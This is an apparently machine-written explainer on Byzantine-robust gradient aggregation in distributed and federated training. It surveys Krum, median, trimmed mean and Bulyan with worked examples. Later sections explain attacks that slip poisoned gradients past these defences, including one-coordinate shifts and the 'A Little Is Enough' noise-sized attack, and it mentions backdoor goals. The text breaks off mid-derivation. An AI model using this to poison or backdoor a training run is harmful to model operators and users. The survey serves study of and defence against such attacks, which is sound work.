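# Attacks that evade Byzantine-robust gradient aggregation in distributed training

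## What problem does robust gradient aggregation address?

Robust gradient aggregation is a family of methods for training a machine-learning model across many machines when some of them may return wrong results. Large models learn from more data than one machine could process in a reasonable time, so developers split the data among many machines. Each machine uses its share to compute a proposed change to the model, and the system merges the proposals into one change, usually by taking a plain average. This works well when every machine computes correctly, but it offers no protection when one does not. Since 2017, researchers have proposed many replacements for the plain average, and others have looked for ways to evade them.

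### One step of training

A model has a long list of numbers called parameters, and a loss function measures how badly the model does on given data. The gradient of the loss is a list of the same length, and each entry is the rate at which the loss rises as the matching parameter increases. Lowering the parameters with positive entries and raising those with negative entries, each by a small amount, therefore reduces the loss. Computing the gradient over the whole dataset at every step would take far too long, so stochastic gradient descent estimates it from a small random sample called a batch.

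Data-parallel training splits the batch among workers. A worker here means a machine, or a group of machines, that computes a gradient on its own share of the data at each step, and n is the number of workers. All of them begin the step with the same parameters x. Worker i computes a gradient gᵢ on its own examples. The system averages the n gradients and moves the parameters against the average, by an amount that depends on the learning rate γ:

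new x = x − γ · (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / n

Every worker takes over the new parameters and the next step begins.

The averaging can happen in two ways. Most papers on this subject assume a central machine, the parameter server, which sends out the parameters, collects the gradients and makes the update. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) uses this setup. Datacenter systems usually have no such server. In the standard scheme, which *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) describes, every worker keeps a full copy of the model. A collective operation called all-reduce gives all the workers the same combined gradient, and the copies stay identical because every worker applies the same update. All-reduce has to run at great scale. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues,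 2025) presents Meta's communication software for clusters of more than 100,000 graphics processors.

The function that turns the n gradients into one is the aggregation rule. In both arrangements the ordinary choice is the average.

### How one worker can set the average

Suppose five workers are training a model with a single parameter. Their honest gradients are 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, which average 1.0. If an attacker controls the worker that would have sent 0.8, the other four gradients add up to 4.2. The attacker can make the average −10 by sending −54.2, because (4.2 − 54.2) / 5 = −10. The parameter then moves ten times as far as it should, in the wrong direction. Sending −9.2 is enough to reverse the step at its normal size.

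The worker can use the same arithmetic to make the average equal any target U, by sending n · U minus the sum of the other gradients. This works in every coordinate at once, so the attacker picks the entire update, even in a model with billions of parameters. Blanchard and colleagues proved the result for every weighted sum in which all the weights are non-zero, so giving some workers smaller weights does not help. The server could set the bad worker's weight to zero, but only if it knew which worker that was.

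Having many honest workers does little to protect a plain average. The attacker has to send a more extreme value, but averaging does not limit how large that value can be. If one of 1,000 workers is malicious and the honest gradients are all close to 1, the attacker can turn the average into −1 by sending about −1,999. A hardware fault that turned an ordinary number into an enormous one would do similar harm.

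Averaging a random subset of the gradients would not reliably exclude a bad worker. Chen, Su and Xu (2017) reject this method in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* because their attacker also knows the server's random choices. Even an attacker without that knowledge could wait, since a fresh subset at each step would eventually include the bad worker.

A better repair is to limit the influence of values that stand out. In the example, the median of the five numbers is 1.0 whether the attacker sends −9.2 or −54.2. Krum, the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean all use some form of this idea. They are robust aggregation rules, meaning that their error stays bounded when a limited number of inputs are arbitrary. They are less effective against an attacker that sends 0.7, because an honest worker might have sent the same value.

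### The Byzantine model

A Byzantine worker is one that may send anything, whether through malice or a fault. All other workers are honest, and f of the n workers are Byzantine.

The term "Byzantine" comes from fault-tolerant computing. In 1982, Lamport, Shostak and Pease asked in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* how a computer system could keep working when a failed component sends conflicting information to different parts of it. They illustrated the problem with generals camped around an enemy city, who must agree on a plan by messenger although some of them may be traitors. Loyal generals follow the agreed procedure, while the traitors "may do anything they wish".

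This pessimistic assumption is useful because nobody has to predict what a failure will look like. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, include faulty communication, numerical errors and crashed devices among the non-malicious causes of Byzantine behaviour. They also note that an attacker only needs to control the link between a worker and the server, not the worker itself.

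The generals' two requirements are that all loyal generals adopt the same plan and that a few traitors cannot make them adopt a bad one. Most of the 1982 paper deals with the first requirement, and its best-known result is that, without signed messages, agreement is possible only if more than two-thirds of the generals are loyal. A trusted parameter server meets the first requirement because one machine makes the decision and sends everyone the same parameters, but the second requirement remains. Lamport and colleagues thought it was hard to formalise and did not try, though they mention a majority vote and a median as ways to combine the generals' reports.

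With a trusted server, the required share of honest workers falls from more than two-thirds to more than half. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) states that no aggregation rule can be robust unless n > 2f, where n is the number of workers and f is the number of Byzantine workers. If half the workers are Byzantine, they can imitate honest workers whose gradients cluster somewhere else, and the server cannot determine from the messages which half is honest.

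Replication, a classical remedy in fault-tolerant computing, has several machines carry out the same operation so that the system can mask the failure of one. Blanchard and colleagues explain that it suits training poorly because the workers must either all process the same data, which gives up the speed that was the reason for using many machines, or vote on an update with no way to check that it was computed from real data. An aggregation rule avoids this loss of speed, but it has to assess the gradients using only the gradients themselves.

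### What the attacker may know

A Byzantine worker can send anything, but the damage it does depends on how well the attacker can choose what it sends. To hit U exactly in the example above, the attacker had to know what the other four workers were sending.

Chen and colleagues assume that Byzantine workers know all the data in the system, the programs that the workers and the server run, and the random numbers the server draws. They cooperate, and the attacker may control a different set of machines at each step. The only restriction is that they cannot alter the data stored on the workers. An attacker who sees all the honest gradients before choosing what to send is called omniscient.

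Baruch and colleagues, by contrast, consider an attacker who sees only the data of the workers it has corrupted. This attacker can still estimate the average and spread of all workers' gradients if the workers draw their data from the same source, because the gradients that the corrupted workers would honestly have computed are then a fair sample of everyone's. The estimates improve with the number of corrupted workers.

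*XFED* (2026), a paper on attacks in federated learning, distinguishes attacks designed against a particular aggregation rule from attacks that work even when the attacker doesn't know which rule the server uses.

A guarantee that holds against an omniscient attacker also holds against every weaker one, so it makes sense to design aggregation rules against the strongest attacker. But a demonstration of an attack that relies on seeing every honest gradient may be little evidence of what an intruder who controls a few machines could do, whereas success with partial knowledge is stronger evidence of a practical threat.

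### Why honest workers disagree

Honest workers send different gradients because each uses different data. This variation, called gradient noise, makes the problem worse because a Byzantine worker's gradient can deviate from the honest ones without standing out. σ denotes the standard deviation of the noise.

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, give a convenient way to measure it. Let G be the true gradient, the one that the entire data distribution would produce. A gradient from a batch of B examples equals G on average, with a variance proportional to 1/B. Its expected squared distance from G, as a fraction of the squared length of G, is

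(noise scale) / B

where the noise scale is the total variance of single-example gradients divided by the squared length of G. When B equals the noise scale, signal and noise are the same size. Below that the noise dominates.

In current measurements, an ordinary worker's gradient is mostly noise. *OpenGNS* (Aach, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recorded the noise scale in more than 400 training runs and found values of up to about a million tokens (pieces of text, roughly words) for language models of 22 million to one billion parameters. If a worker handles 10,000 tokens per step in a run with a noise scale of a million, the ratio of noise scale to tokens per step is 100. This ratio compares squared lengths, so the noise in that worker's gradient is about ten times as long as the signal. Two honest workers' gradients will therefore be almost at right angles. The noise shrinks to the size of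 the signal only when the gradients of 100 such workers are averaged.

Hardly any single honest gradient points the right way, so an aggregation rule cannot recognise honest gradients by their direction. It can check whether a gradient lies within the usual spread, but with so much noise, that spread leaves an attacker a lot of room. The spread also grows with model size. If the standard deviation is σ in each coordinate, honest gradients in a model with d parameters typically lie a distance of σ√d from the true gradient, and for a billion parameters √d is over 30,000.

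The room that gradient noise gives an attacker also tends to grow during a run. McCandlish and colleagues found that the noise scale rises as the loss falls. Aach and colleagues found that it is roughly the same across model sizes at equal loss, and that larger models reach higher values mainly because they reach lower losses. So with a fixed batch size per worker, honest gradients become noisier relative to the signal as the model improves. Larger batches reduce the noise, but halving its standard deviation σ takes four times as much data per worker.

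In the Byzantine generals problem, a few traitors can change the vote between attack and retreat only when the loyal generals are almost evenly divided. Lamport and colleagues were not very worried about this, because in that case neither decision is a bad one. Their argument does not transfer well to training, where honest workers disagree at every step and a small change that would be harmless once may not be harmless if the attacker repeats it over thousands of steps.

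Honest updates differ more when participants hold different kinds of data than when they differ only through random sampling. This is common in federated learning, where devices or organisations keep their data private and send only model updates. Malinovskii (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization*, describes how these differences in data pull updates towards different solutions, which makes an unusual but honest participant harder to tell from a malicious one.

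Robust gradient aggregation is a case of what statisticians call robust mean estimation. Given n vectors, of which up to f are arbitrary, the aggregation rule must return something close to the average of the rest, which come from honest workers. The bias of the aggregate is the distance between the rule's output and this honest average. Bareilles and colleagues compare the squared bias with the variance of the honest vectors, which is sensible because disagreement among honest workers limits how well any rule can do.

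### What the attacker wants

An untargeted attack is meant to lower the model's overall performance, while a backdoor attack is meant to make it misbehave only on inputs the attacker chooses. Baruch and colleagues give the examples of an image classifier that mistakes one specific person for another and one that assigns a fixed label to any picture with a small square in the corner. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) also lists targeted attacks, which lower performance on a particular subgroup of the data.

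Researchers disagree about which goal is more serious. Baruch and colleagues find untargeted attacks not very interesting because the attacker gains nothing later on, and the operator will see the accuracy drop and can block groups of workers until they find the malicious one. *XFED* ranks untargeted attacks as more severe because they can cripple the whole model. Baruch and colleagues' view seems right for an attack that wrecks training. It is less convincing for one that makes the model somewhat worse, because the operator of a large run has no model trained without the attack to compare it with and may blame the data or the learning rate. A backdoor is even harder to notice, since ordinary tests do not contain the trigger.

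### Why the research centres on federated learning

Most of this literature concerns federated learning, or at least training with a central parameter server, because trust is weakest there. Chen and colleagues contrast training in a cloud, which its operator secures through system design, hardware and monitoring, with training on the public's own devices, which outsiders can reprogram. Malinovskii adds that a federated server has no access to its participants' data or computations. In a datacenter run, one operator controls all the workers and decides what data each gets. All-reduce also sums the gradients as they travel between machines, so ordinarily no single machine holds all n separate gradients, which a robust rule would need to compare.

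## How do Krum, the median and the trimmed mean work, and what do they guarantee?

Some classical robust rules treat each coordinate separately, and others measure distances between whole gradients. Below, gᵢ is the gradient that worker i sends, and gᵢ[k] is its k-th coordinate, the entry for the k-th parameter.

### Rules that work coordinate by coordinate

The coordinate-wise median takes the middle of the n values in each coordinate:

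output[k] = median of g₁[k], …, gₙ[k]

If fewer than half the workers are Byzantine, the median in each coordinate lies between the smallest and largest honest values. The output vector usually matches no single worker's gradient, because different workers supply the median in different coordinates.

The trimmed mean drops the f largest and f smallest values in each coordinate and averages the rest:

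output[k] = average of the n − 2f values that remain

A Byzantine value can survive trimming only if it lies between honest values. The rule drops f values above it and f below it, and there are only f − 1 other Byzantine workers, so at least one dropped value on each side must be honest. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, worked out how accurately a model can learn under the median and under the trimmed mean.

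### Rules that compare whole gradients

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to the n gradients:

output = the v that minimises ‖v − g₁‖ + … + ‖v − gₙ‖

where ‖·‖ is ordinary Euclidean length. With a single parameter it is the same as the median. For longer gradients no formula gives it directly, but Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD*, note that a server can approximate it in little more time than it needs for an average. The 2017 method of Chen, Su and Xu first sorts the workers into groups, averages within each group, and takes the geometric median of the group averages. Yin and colleagues point out that this fails if every group contains a Byzantine worker.

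Krum outputs one of the n gradients unchanged. Blanchard and colleagues showed that a simpler rule, which picks the gradient with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, tolerates one Byzantine worker but not two. One of the two sends an extreme vector that moves the average of all n gradients far from the honest gradients, and the other sends exactly that average. The rule then picks the second worker's vector, because no point has a smaller sum of squared distances to a set of vectors than their average.

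Krum avoids this trap by ignoring distant vectors. It gives each gradient a score:

score(i) = sum of ‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖² over the n − f − 2 gradients gⱼ nearest to gᵢ

and outputs the gradient with the lowest score. An honest worker has n − f − 1 honest peers, so its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours can be no further away than its furthest honest peer, whatever the Byzantine workers send. A Byzantine gradient wins only if its score is at least as low. Some of its neighbours must be honest when n > 2f + 2, which is the condition Krum requires, so a winning Byzantine gradient has to lie close to honest ones.

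Krum selects a single gradient, which wastes the other workers' computation. MultiKrum instead averages the m gradients with the lowest scores, so Krum is the case m = 1. Blanchard and colleagues described a slower version that runs Krum m times and removes the selected gradient after each run. They left open whether the faster version, which computes the scores only once, has the same guarantee.

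### An example with two crude outliers

Suppose seven workers train a model with one parameter. Five are honest and send 0.5, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4, which average 1.0. The two Byzantine workers send −65 and −10. The average of all seven values is −10, exactly what the second Byzantine worker sent. The total squared distance from −10 to the other values is about 3,630, while the lowest total for any honest value is about 4,402. A rule that picked the value with the smallest total squared distance to the others would therefore choose −10.

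The median of the seven numbers is 0.9. The trimmed mean drops −65, −10, 1.2 and 1.4 and averages the other three, which gives 0.8. Krum adds up each value's squared distances to its three nearest neighbours, because 7 − 2 − 2 = 3:

| Value sent | Three nearest neighbours | Krum score |
|---|---|---|
| −65 | −10, 0.5, 0.9 | 11,658 |
| −10 | 0.5, 0.9, 1.0 | 350 |
| 0.5 | 0.9, 1.0, 1.2 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 1.0, 1.2, 0.5 | 0.26 |
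| 1.0 | 0.9, 1.2, 1.4 | 0.21 |
| 1.2 | 1.0, 1.4, 0.9 | 0.17 |
| 1.4 | 1.2, 1.0, 0.9 | 0.45 |

Krum outputs 1.2. MultiKrum with m = 5 averages the five honest values and gets 1.0, the right answer. None of these outputs would change if the first Byzantine worker sent −65 million.

The median, the trimmed mean and Krum all reject the outliers, but they still miss the honest average by 0.1 or 0.2. The two low outliers make the trimmed mean discard the two highest honest values, and they shift the median one place down. Krum misses because it selects a single honest gradient, which is a noisy estimate of the average of all five.

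### What the first proofs guaranteed

Blanchard and colleagues asked that the output should, on average, point in roughly the same direction as the true gradient. They proved that Krum achieves this if

η · √d · σ < ‖g‖

where g is the true gradient, √d · σ is the typical length of the noise in one worker's gradient, and η is a factor that depends on n and f:

η² = 2 · (n − f + [f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1)] / (n − 2f − 2))

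For 50 workers of which 5 are Byzantine, η is about 12.6, so the true gradient has to be more than twelve times as long as the noise. Language-model training is far from this. In the earlier example, the noise was ten times as long as the gradient at 10,000 tokens per worker, so each worker would need about 160 million tokens per step to meet Krum's condition. Xie and colleagues proved a similar result for the coordinate-wise median with the smaller factor √(n − f), but each worker would still need 45 million tokens per step.

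These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so an attack can fail even when a run does not meet them. But every run eventually stops meeting them, because the true gradient shrinks as the model approaches a good solution and the noise does not. Blanchard and colleagues therefore prove only that training reaches a region where the loss is "almost flat" compared with the noise. They say Byzantine workers may be able to use the noise in that region to bias the server's choice.

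Yin and colleagues measured a different thing, the error in the final parameters when each worker holds a fixed set of N examples. For strongly convex losses, which are shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, gradient descent with the trimmed mean has an error of order

f / (n√N) + 1 / √(nN)

up to constants and logarithmic factors. The second term is the ordinary error from having only nN examples in total. The first is the price of the Byzantine workers. With 100 workers, 10 of them Byzantine, and 10,000 examples each, both terms equal 0.001. Adding workers while the Byzantine share stays at 10% shrinks the second term and leaves the first where it was. Yin and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can do better than this in order of magnitude. The median has an additional error of order 1/N, which arises when the gradients have a lopsided distribution, and matches the best possible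 rate if each worker has at least about as many examples as there are workers.

### Hiding a large change in one coordinate

Krum compares gradients only by their total distance across all coordinates, so in a large model it can miss a large change to a single coordinate. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018) showed in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* that the size of the change an attacker can make to one coordinate without being rejected grows with √d, where d is the number of parameters.

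To see why, suppose honest gradients vary with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. The squared distance between two honest gradients is then about 2dσ², because d small differences add up. The honest average is closer to everyone. Its squared distance to a typical honest gradient is only about dσ². If an attacker sends that average with an extra amount Δ added to one coordinate, the squared distance becomes about

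dσ² + Δ²

which stays below the honest figure of 2dσ² as long as Δ is less than about √d · σ. For a model with a billion parameters, that is over 30,000 standard deviations in a coordinate where honest workers rarely stray by more than a few. Several Byzantine workers who send the same vector do better still, since their distances to one another are zero. The coordinate-wise median would discard the planted value immediately, because it looks at that coordinate alone.

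This can happen despite Blanchard and colleagues' theorem, which guarantees only that training will settle where the gradient is small. The loss of a neural network has many such places, and some correspond to useless models. El Mhamdi and colleagues used the attack to steer training towards them, severely damaging image classifiers trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs).

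Accidental corruption can also defeat Krum. Xie and colleagues consider errors that affect different coordinates of different workers' gradients, as might happen if something alters data on the network. If every gradient has at least one bad coordinate, any rule that returns one of its inputs, as Krum does, must return a bad gradient. The coordinate-wise median still works if fewer than half of the values in each coordinate are bad.

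### Bulyan

El Mhamdi and colleagues proposed Bulyan as a defense against their own attack. It combines the two approaches. The first stage runs Krum repeatedly, each time moving the chosen gradient from the pool to a selected set. The second stage takes the median of the selected gradients at each coordinate and averages the values nearest to it. A gradient with one enormous value may get through the first stage, but the second will leave that value out of the average.

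Published versions of Bulyan differ slightly in how many gradients they select. In the version in *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021), the first stage selects n − 2f − 2 gradients and the second averages the n − 4f − 2 values nearest the median. Up to f of the selected gradients may be Byzantine, so the median is safe only if the first stage selects at least 2f + 1. Bulyan therefore requires n − 2f − 2 ≥ 2f + 1, which simplifies to n ≥ 4f + 3.

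Bulyan therefore tolerates far fewer Byzantine workers, at most 11 out of 50, compared with 23 for Krum and 24 for the median and trimmed mean. It also discards more values from honest workers. With f = 5 it averages 28 of the 50 values in each coordinate, and with f = 11 only 4, so its output is noisier and training needs larger batches to compensate.

In return, the possible error in one coordinate no longer grows with the size of the model. The attacker can still shift each coordinate by an amount comparable to the spread of the honest workers' values in that coordinate, and Baruch and colleagues later evaded both stages with changes of that size.

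### The robustness coefficient κ*

Blanchard and colleagues' guarantee depends on how the noise compares with the true gradient, so it is awkward for comparing rules. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, compared the error with the honest variance instead. They call a rule (f, κ)-robust if its squared bias is never more than κ times the variance of the honest gradients. A rule that satisfies this for one κ also satisfies it for every larger one, so two analyses of the same rule can arrive at different figures. Bareilles and colleagues removed the ambiguity by defining the robustness coefficient κ* as the smallest κ that works:

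κ* = the largest possible value of ‖output − honest average‖² / (honest variance)

The honest variance is the average squared Euclidean distance of the honest gradients from their mean. The maximum runs over every set of n vectors and every choice of n − f of them as the honest ones, because the rule has no information about which workers are honest.

In the seven-worker example, the honest variance is 0.092. The trimmed mean's error was 0.2, so its ratio of squared error to variance was 0.04 / 0.092, or about 0.43. κ* is the largest ratio that any seven vectors could produce.

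No rule can have a κ* below f / (n − 2f). Allouah and colleagues prove this with a single parameter, for which n − f workers send 0 and f workers send 1. If the workers who sent 0 are the honest ones, the honest variance is zero and the rule has to output 0. But the workers who sent 1 might all be honest, and f of those who sent 0 might be Byzantine. The honest average is then f / (n − f) and the honest variance is f(n − 2f) / (n − f)². The rule receives the same numbers in both cases, so it outputs 0 again, and the ratio of its squared error to the honest variance is f / (n − 2f).

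With 50 workers, this minimum is 5/40 = 0.125 if 5 are Byzantine and 20/10 = 2 if 20 are, so quadrupling the number of Byzantine workers makes the minimum 16 times as large.

For particular rules, mathematicians have upper and lower bounds on κ* but not yet its exact value. Bareilles and colleagues proved that Krum's lies between

(n − 2) / (n − 2f + 2) and (√2 + 1)² · (n − f) / (n − 2f)

when n is even. For MultiKrum with m = n − f they proved an upper bound of

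(n − f) / (n − 2f) · [√((n − 2f)/(n − f)) + √(2f/(n − f)) + f/(n − f)]²

and, if n > 3f, a lower bound of 4f / (n − 2f). They describe this as the first proof that MultiKrum is robust, which needs some qualification. Blanchard and colleagues had sketched a proof for their slower version, and Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums*, proved a related property for a slightly modified MultiKrum. The bounds on κ* are new.

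Putting these results together with those of Allouah and colleagues for the other rules gives the following ranges for 50 workers:

| Rule | κ* with f = 5 | κ* with f = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Best that any rule could achieve | at least 0.125 | at least 2 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.125 to 0.84 | 2 to 36 |
| Median and geometric median | 0.96 to 5.1 | 2 to 36 |
| MultiKrum (m = n − f) | 0.5 to 2.6 | 2 to 17.3 |
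| Krum | 1.14 to 6.6 | 4 to 17.5 |

(Both papers analyse a version of Krum that scores each gradient on n − f − 1 neighbours, one more than the original.)

With 5 Byzantine workers, the trimmed mean's worst case is certainly better than Krum's or the median's, because the top of its range is below the bottom of theirs. It is unclear whether it also beats MultiKrum. With 20, the ranges overlap so much that the bounds barely rank the rules. MultiKrum's upper bound is lower than Krum's in both columns, which fits the experiments that Bareilles and colleagues cite, where MultiKrum usually does better. However, the two rules' ranges overlap, so the bounds do not prove that MultiKrum is better.

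The lower bounds come from examples in which the rules fail. For Krum, suppose 24 of 50 workers send 1 and 26 send 0, with 5 of the zeros coming from Byzantine workers. The honest workers' average is 0.53, but the Byzantine workers make 0 the overall majority, so Krum outputs 0. A single Byzantine worker can do this among any number of honest workers if they are almost evenly split. This is why the coefficients of Krum, the median and the geometric median stay near 1 or above a fixed constant even when f is a tiny fraction of n, while the trimmed mean's coefficient falls towards zero.

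Suppose 5 honest workers send −1 to MultiKrum, 40 honest workers send 0, and 5 Byzantine workers send 0.99. MultiKrum has to leave out five gradients. The Byzantine gradients are slightly less extreme than the −1s and so slightly closer to the rest, which means MultiKrum keeps them and drops the five honest −1s. The output is +0.11, while the honest average is −0.11, so the update has the wrong sign.

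Allouah and colleagues improve the weaker rules with a step they call nearest neighbour mixing. Before aggregation, the server replaces each gradient with the average of its n − f nearest neighbours, itself included. This makes the gradients much more alike, which lowers the possible error of any rule whose error depends on their variance. They proved that, after mixing, the variance of the honest vectors plus the squared shift in their average is at most 8f / (n − f) times the original variance. For one Byzantine worker in 1,000, that is a reduction of more than a hundredfold. For 5 in 50 the factor is 0.89, so the guaranteed reduction is small, and for 20 in 50 it is above 1, so no reduction is guaranteed. Mixing also cannot take any rule below the minimum of f / (n − 2f).

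All of these bounds are multiples of the variance among honest gradients, so they permit some bias unless the honest workers agree exactly. With 5 Byzantine workers in 50, even an ideal rule has a worst-case bias of √0.125, or about 0.35, times the typical distance between an honest gradient and the honest average. If the noise is ten times as long as the true gradient, as in the language-model example, the bias is about 3.5 times the length of the true gradient with 5 Byzantine workers and about 14 times with 20.

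These are worst cases over every arrangement of honest gradients, including the clumps of identical values in the examples. Real gradient noise is harder for an attacker to exploit, and rules that use more information about its shape, such as spectral rules, can take advantage of that. But κ* gives no guarantee against an attacker who stays within the honest spread.

The permitted bias also limits the final model. Allouah and colleagues proved that if workers compute exact gradients on data that differ from worker to worker, the squared length of the gradient at the end of training is at most

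4κG² + (a term that shrinks in proportion to 1 / number of steps)

where G² limits the variance between the workers' gradients. More steps reduce the second term but do nothing about the first.

### The cost when nobody attacks

Robust rules limit the influence of unusual gradients, but an unusual gradient may come from an honest worker and contain information that the others lack. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2021) showed that several classical rules can fail for this reason even with no Byzantine workers.

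In a simple example, an odd number of workers each send +1 or −1 with equal probability, so the true gradient is 0. The average gets closer to 0 as the number of workers grows, but Krum, the median and Bulyan always output +1 or −1, however many workers there are. If each worker instead sends +1 with probability 60%, the true gradient is 0.2, but the median of a large number of workers is almost always 1, five times the true gradient.

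These rules can also fail when the noise has a single peak but is lopsided. Karimireddy and colleagues give an example in which values of 1 or more have probability density 3/x⁴, so most are close to 1 and a few are much larger. The mean is 1.5, but the median is only about 1.26 because it does not depend on how large the rare values are. Adding workers does not help, because the median of more and more samples converges to 1.26. They prove that on some simple convex problems, ordinary training reaches the best solution but the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and Krum never do, for any number of workers.

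Karimireddy and colleagues saw the same thing in an experiment with an altered version of MNIST. Each digit class was half as common as the one before, so the two most common classes made up about 75% of the images. They divided the shuffled data among 16 honest workers, each of which computed its gradient from one image at a time. Gradients from images of the same class are similar, so those from the common classes formed the majority and the rules discarded the others as outliers. With Krum, the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median, accuracy stopped at about 75% because the model learned two classes and ignored the other eight. The test images had the same imbalance, and on a balanced test set such a model would get only about 20% right. The trimmed mean was not limited to 75%, since it keeps some of the less common values.

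One image per worker is an extreme setting. With larger batches, each worker's gradient averages over many examples, so the distribution becomes more symmetric and the median moves closer to the mean. This is why the extra error that Yin and colleagues found for the median falls as 1/N, faster than the ordinary noise. When Xie and colleagues trained on the standard version of MNIST with 20 honest workers, the rules differed very little. MultiKrum and the geometric median did as well as plain averaging, the coordinate-wise median was slightly slower, and Krum was among the slowest.

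Training with Krum is slow because Krum passes on only one worker's gradient, whereas averaging n honest gradients divides the variance of the noise by n. In the language-model example, every update with Krum would contain noise ten times as long as the gradient. Krum also takes a lot of computation because it compares every pair of gradients. With 1,000 workers, it computes about 500,000 distances per step, each over all the model's parameters, while the work for a median grows roughly in proportion to the number of workers.

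Karimireddy and colleagues conclude that the median and Krum may be good enough for standard image recognition with large batches, where the noise is close to Gaussian. They advise caution with small batches, imbalanced data and language tasks, where a few very large gradients can make up much of the average.

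## How can changes within normal gradient noise defeat these rules?

The crude outliers in the seven-worker example did little harm because they lay far from everything else. In *A Little Is Enough*, Baruch and colleagues instead have all the Byzantine workers send the same vector, which differs from the honest average by a small amount in every coordinate. An honest worker could plausibly have sent any one of these values. Krum, the trimmed mean and Bulyan all fail to filter out this vector, and in the experiments all three did worse than a plain average.

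### The attack step by step

At each training step, the Byzantine workers first compute the gradients that they would honestly have sent. From these the attacker calculates a mean μ[k] and a standard deviation σ[k] for every coordinate k. All f Byzantine workers then send

malicious value[k] = μ[k] − z · σ[k]

where z is a single number that sets the strength of the attack. (In the original experiments the workers send updated parameters instead of gradients, and the attacker adds z · σ. For a single step this has the same effect, because a lower gradient means a higher parameter.)

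The honest workers in the seven-worker example sent 0.5, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4. Their mean is 1.0 and their standard deviation is about 0.3, so with z = 1 both Byzantine workers send 0.7. The table compares the results with those for the crude outliers:

| Rule | Output when the Byzantine workers send −65 and −10 | Output when both send 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −10 | 0.91 |
| Median | 0.9 | 0.9 |
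| MultiKrum (m = 5) | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.8 | 0.87 |
| Krum | 1.2 | 0.7 |

Krum now outputs the malicious value, 0.7. Its two copies are at distance zero from each other and have honest neighbours at 0.5 and 0.9, so each gets a score of 0.08, lower than the best honest score of 0.09. The plain average, which failed against the crude outliers, is now closest to the right answer.

None of these errors looks serious, because the honest mean in this example is more than three times the standard deviation. In real training, the noise is usually larger than the signal. If every value in the example were 0.9 lower, the honest mean would be 0.1 with the same spread, and the malicious value would be −0.2. Krum would output −0.2 and the trimmed mean would be −0.03, both with the wrong sign. The median would be 0, and the plain average would still be just above zero.

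Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Byzantine-robust Federated Learning through Collaborative Malicious Gradient Filtering*, explain the damage in terms of these signs. If a rule outputs the malicious value, a positive coordinate changes sign once z exceeds μ[k] / σ[k]. They note that the standard deviations in Baruch and colleagues' experiments were mostly larger than the means, so a small z reverses many coordinates. Where the honest mean is negative, the attack makes the step too large instead. In the earlier language-model example, where a worker's noise is ten times as long as the true gradient, μ[k] / σ[k] is typically about 0.1, so a slightly larger z would reverse a typical positive coordinate. Honest noise can also reverse coordinates at any single step, but it largely cancels over time, whereas the attack pushes in the same direction at every step.

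Xu and colleagues showed that the sign changes can be detected. They recorded the proportions of positive and negative entries while training image classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and built a filter based on the noticeably different proportions in a vector made with this formula. The filter works because the basic attack lowers every coordinate. But the range above the mean is just as wide, and the backdoor version of the attack uses both sides.

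### How well can the attacker estimate the noise?

An attacker who sees only the Byzantine workers' data has to estimate each coordinate's mean from a small sample. With 12 Byzantine workers, the estimate is typically off by σ/√12, or about 0.29σ. Baruch and colleagues used at most z = 1.5 in their experiments, partly to leave room for such errors.

A referee of the paper by Baruch and colleagues noted that the submission did not make clear whether the attacker in the experiments used only the Byzantine workers' data. If it used everyone's, the referee wrote, the experiments would not support the claim that the attack works without seeing the honest gradients. The written algorithm takes only the Byzantine workers' values as input, and the sampling error above is small enough that the claim is plausible. Many later papers give the attacker full knowledge anyway. *Byzantines can also Learn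 from History* (Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues, 2022), for example, assumes an attacker who can predict the honest workers' gradients but does not know which aggregation rule the server uses.

The attacker doesn't need to know which aggregation rule the server uses, because the same vector works against several rules. Baruch and colleagues consider this one of the attack's main strengths.

### Why Krum selects the malicious gradient

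Two honest gradients, as before, are a squared distance of about 2dσ² apart. The malicious vector contains no random noise, only the fixed shift of zσ in each coordinate, so its squared distance to an honest gradient is about

dσ² + d(zσ)² = (1 + z²) · dσ²

For any z below 1, the expected squared distance from the malicious vector to each honest gradient is less than 2dσ², the expected squared distance between two honest gradients. The malicious vector therefore gets the lowest score, even if only one Byzantine worker sends it.

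El Mhamdi and colleagues' attack puts all of this dσ² allowance into a single coordinate. Baruch and colleagues' attack divides it among all d coordinates, so a coordinate-wise check finds no extreme values.

Comparing gradients by direction instead of distance doesn't help much. Xu and colleagues proved that for a small enough z, the malicious gradient can be closer to the average gradient than some honest gradients are, and can also have a higher cosine similarity to it (that is, point in a more similar direction). They conclude that the malicious gradient can appear "safer" than an honest one under Krum and Bulyan.

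Sending several copies lets the attacker use a larger z, since identical vectors are at distance zero. With 51 workers, of which 12 are Byzantine, Krum adds up the 37 smallest squared distances for each vector. For a malicious vector, 11 of those are zero and the other 26 are (1 + z²) · dσ². An honest vector has 37 distances of about 2dσ², so the malicious one wins if

26 · (1 + z²) < 37 · 2

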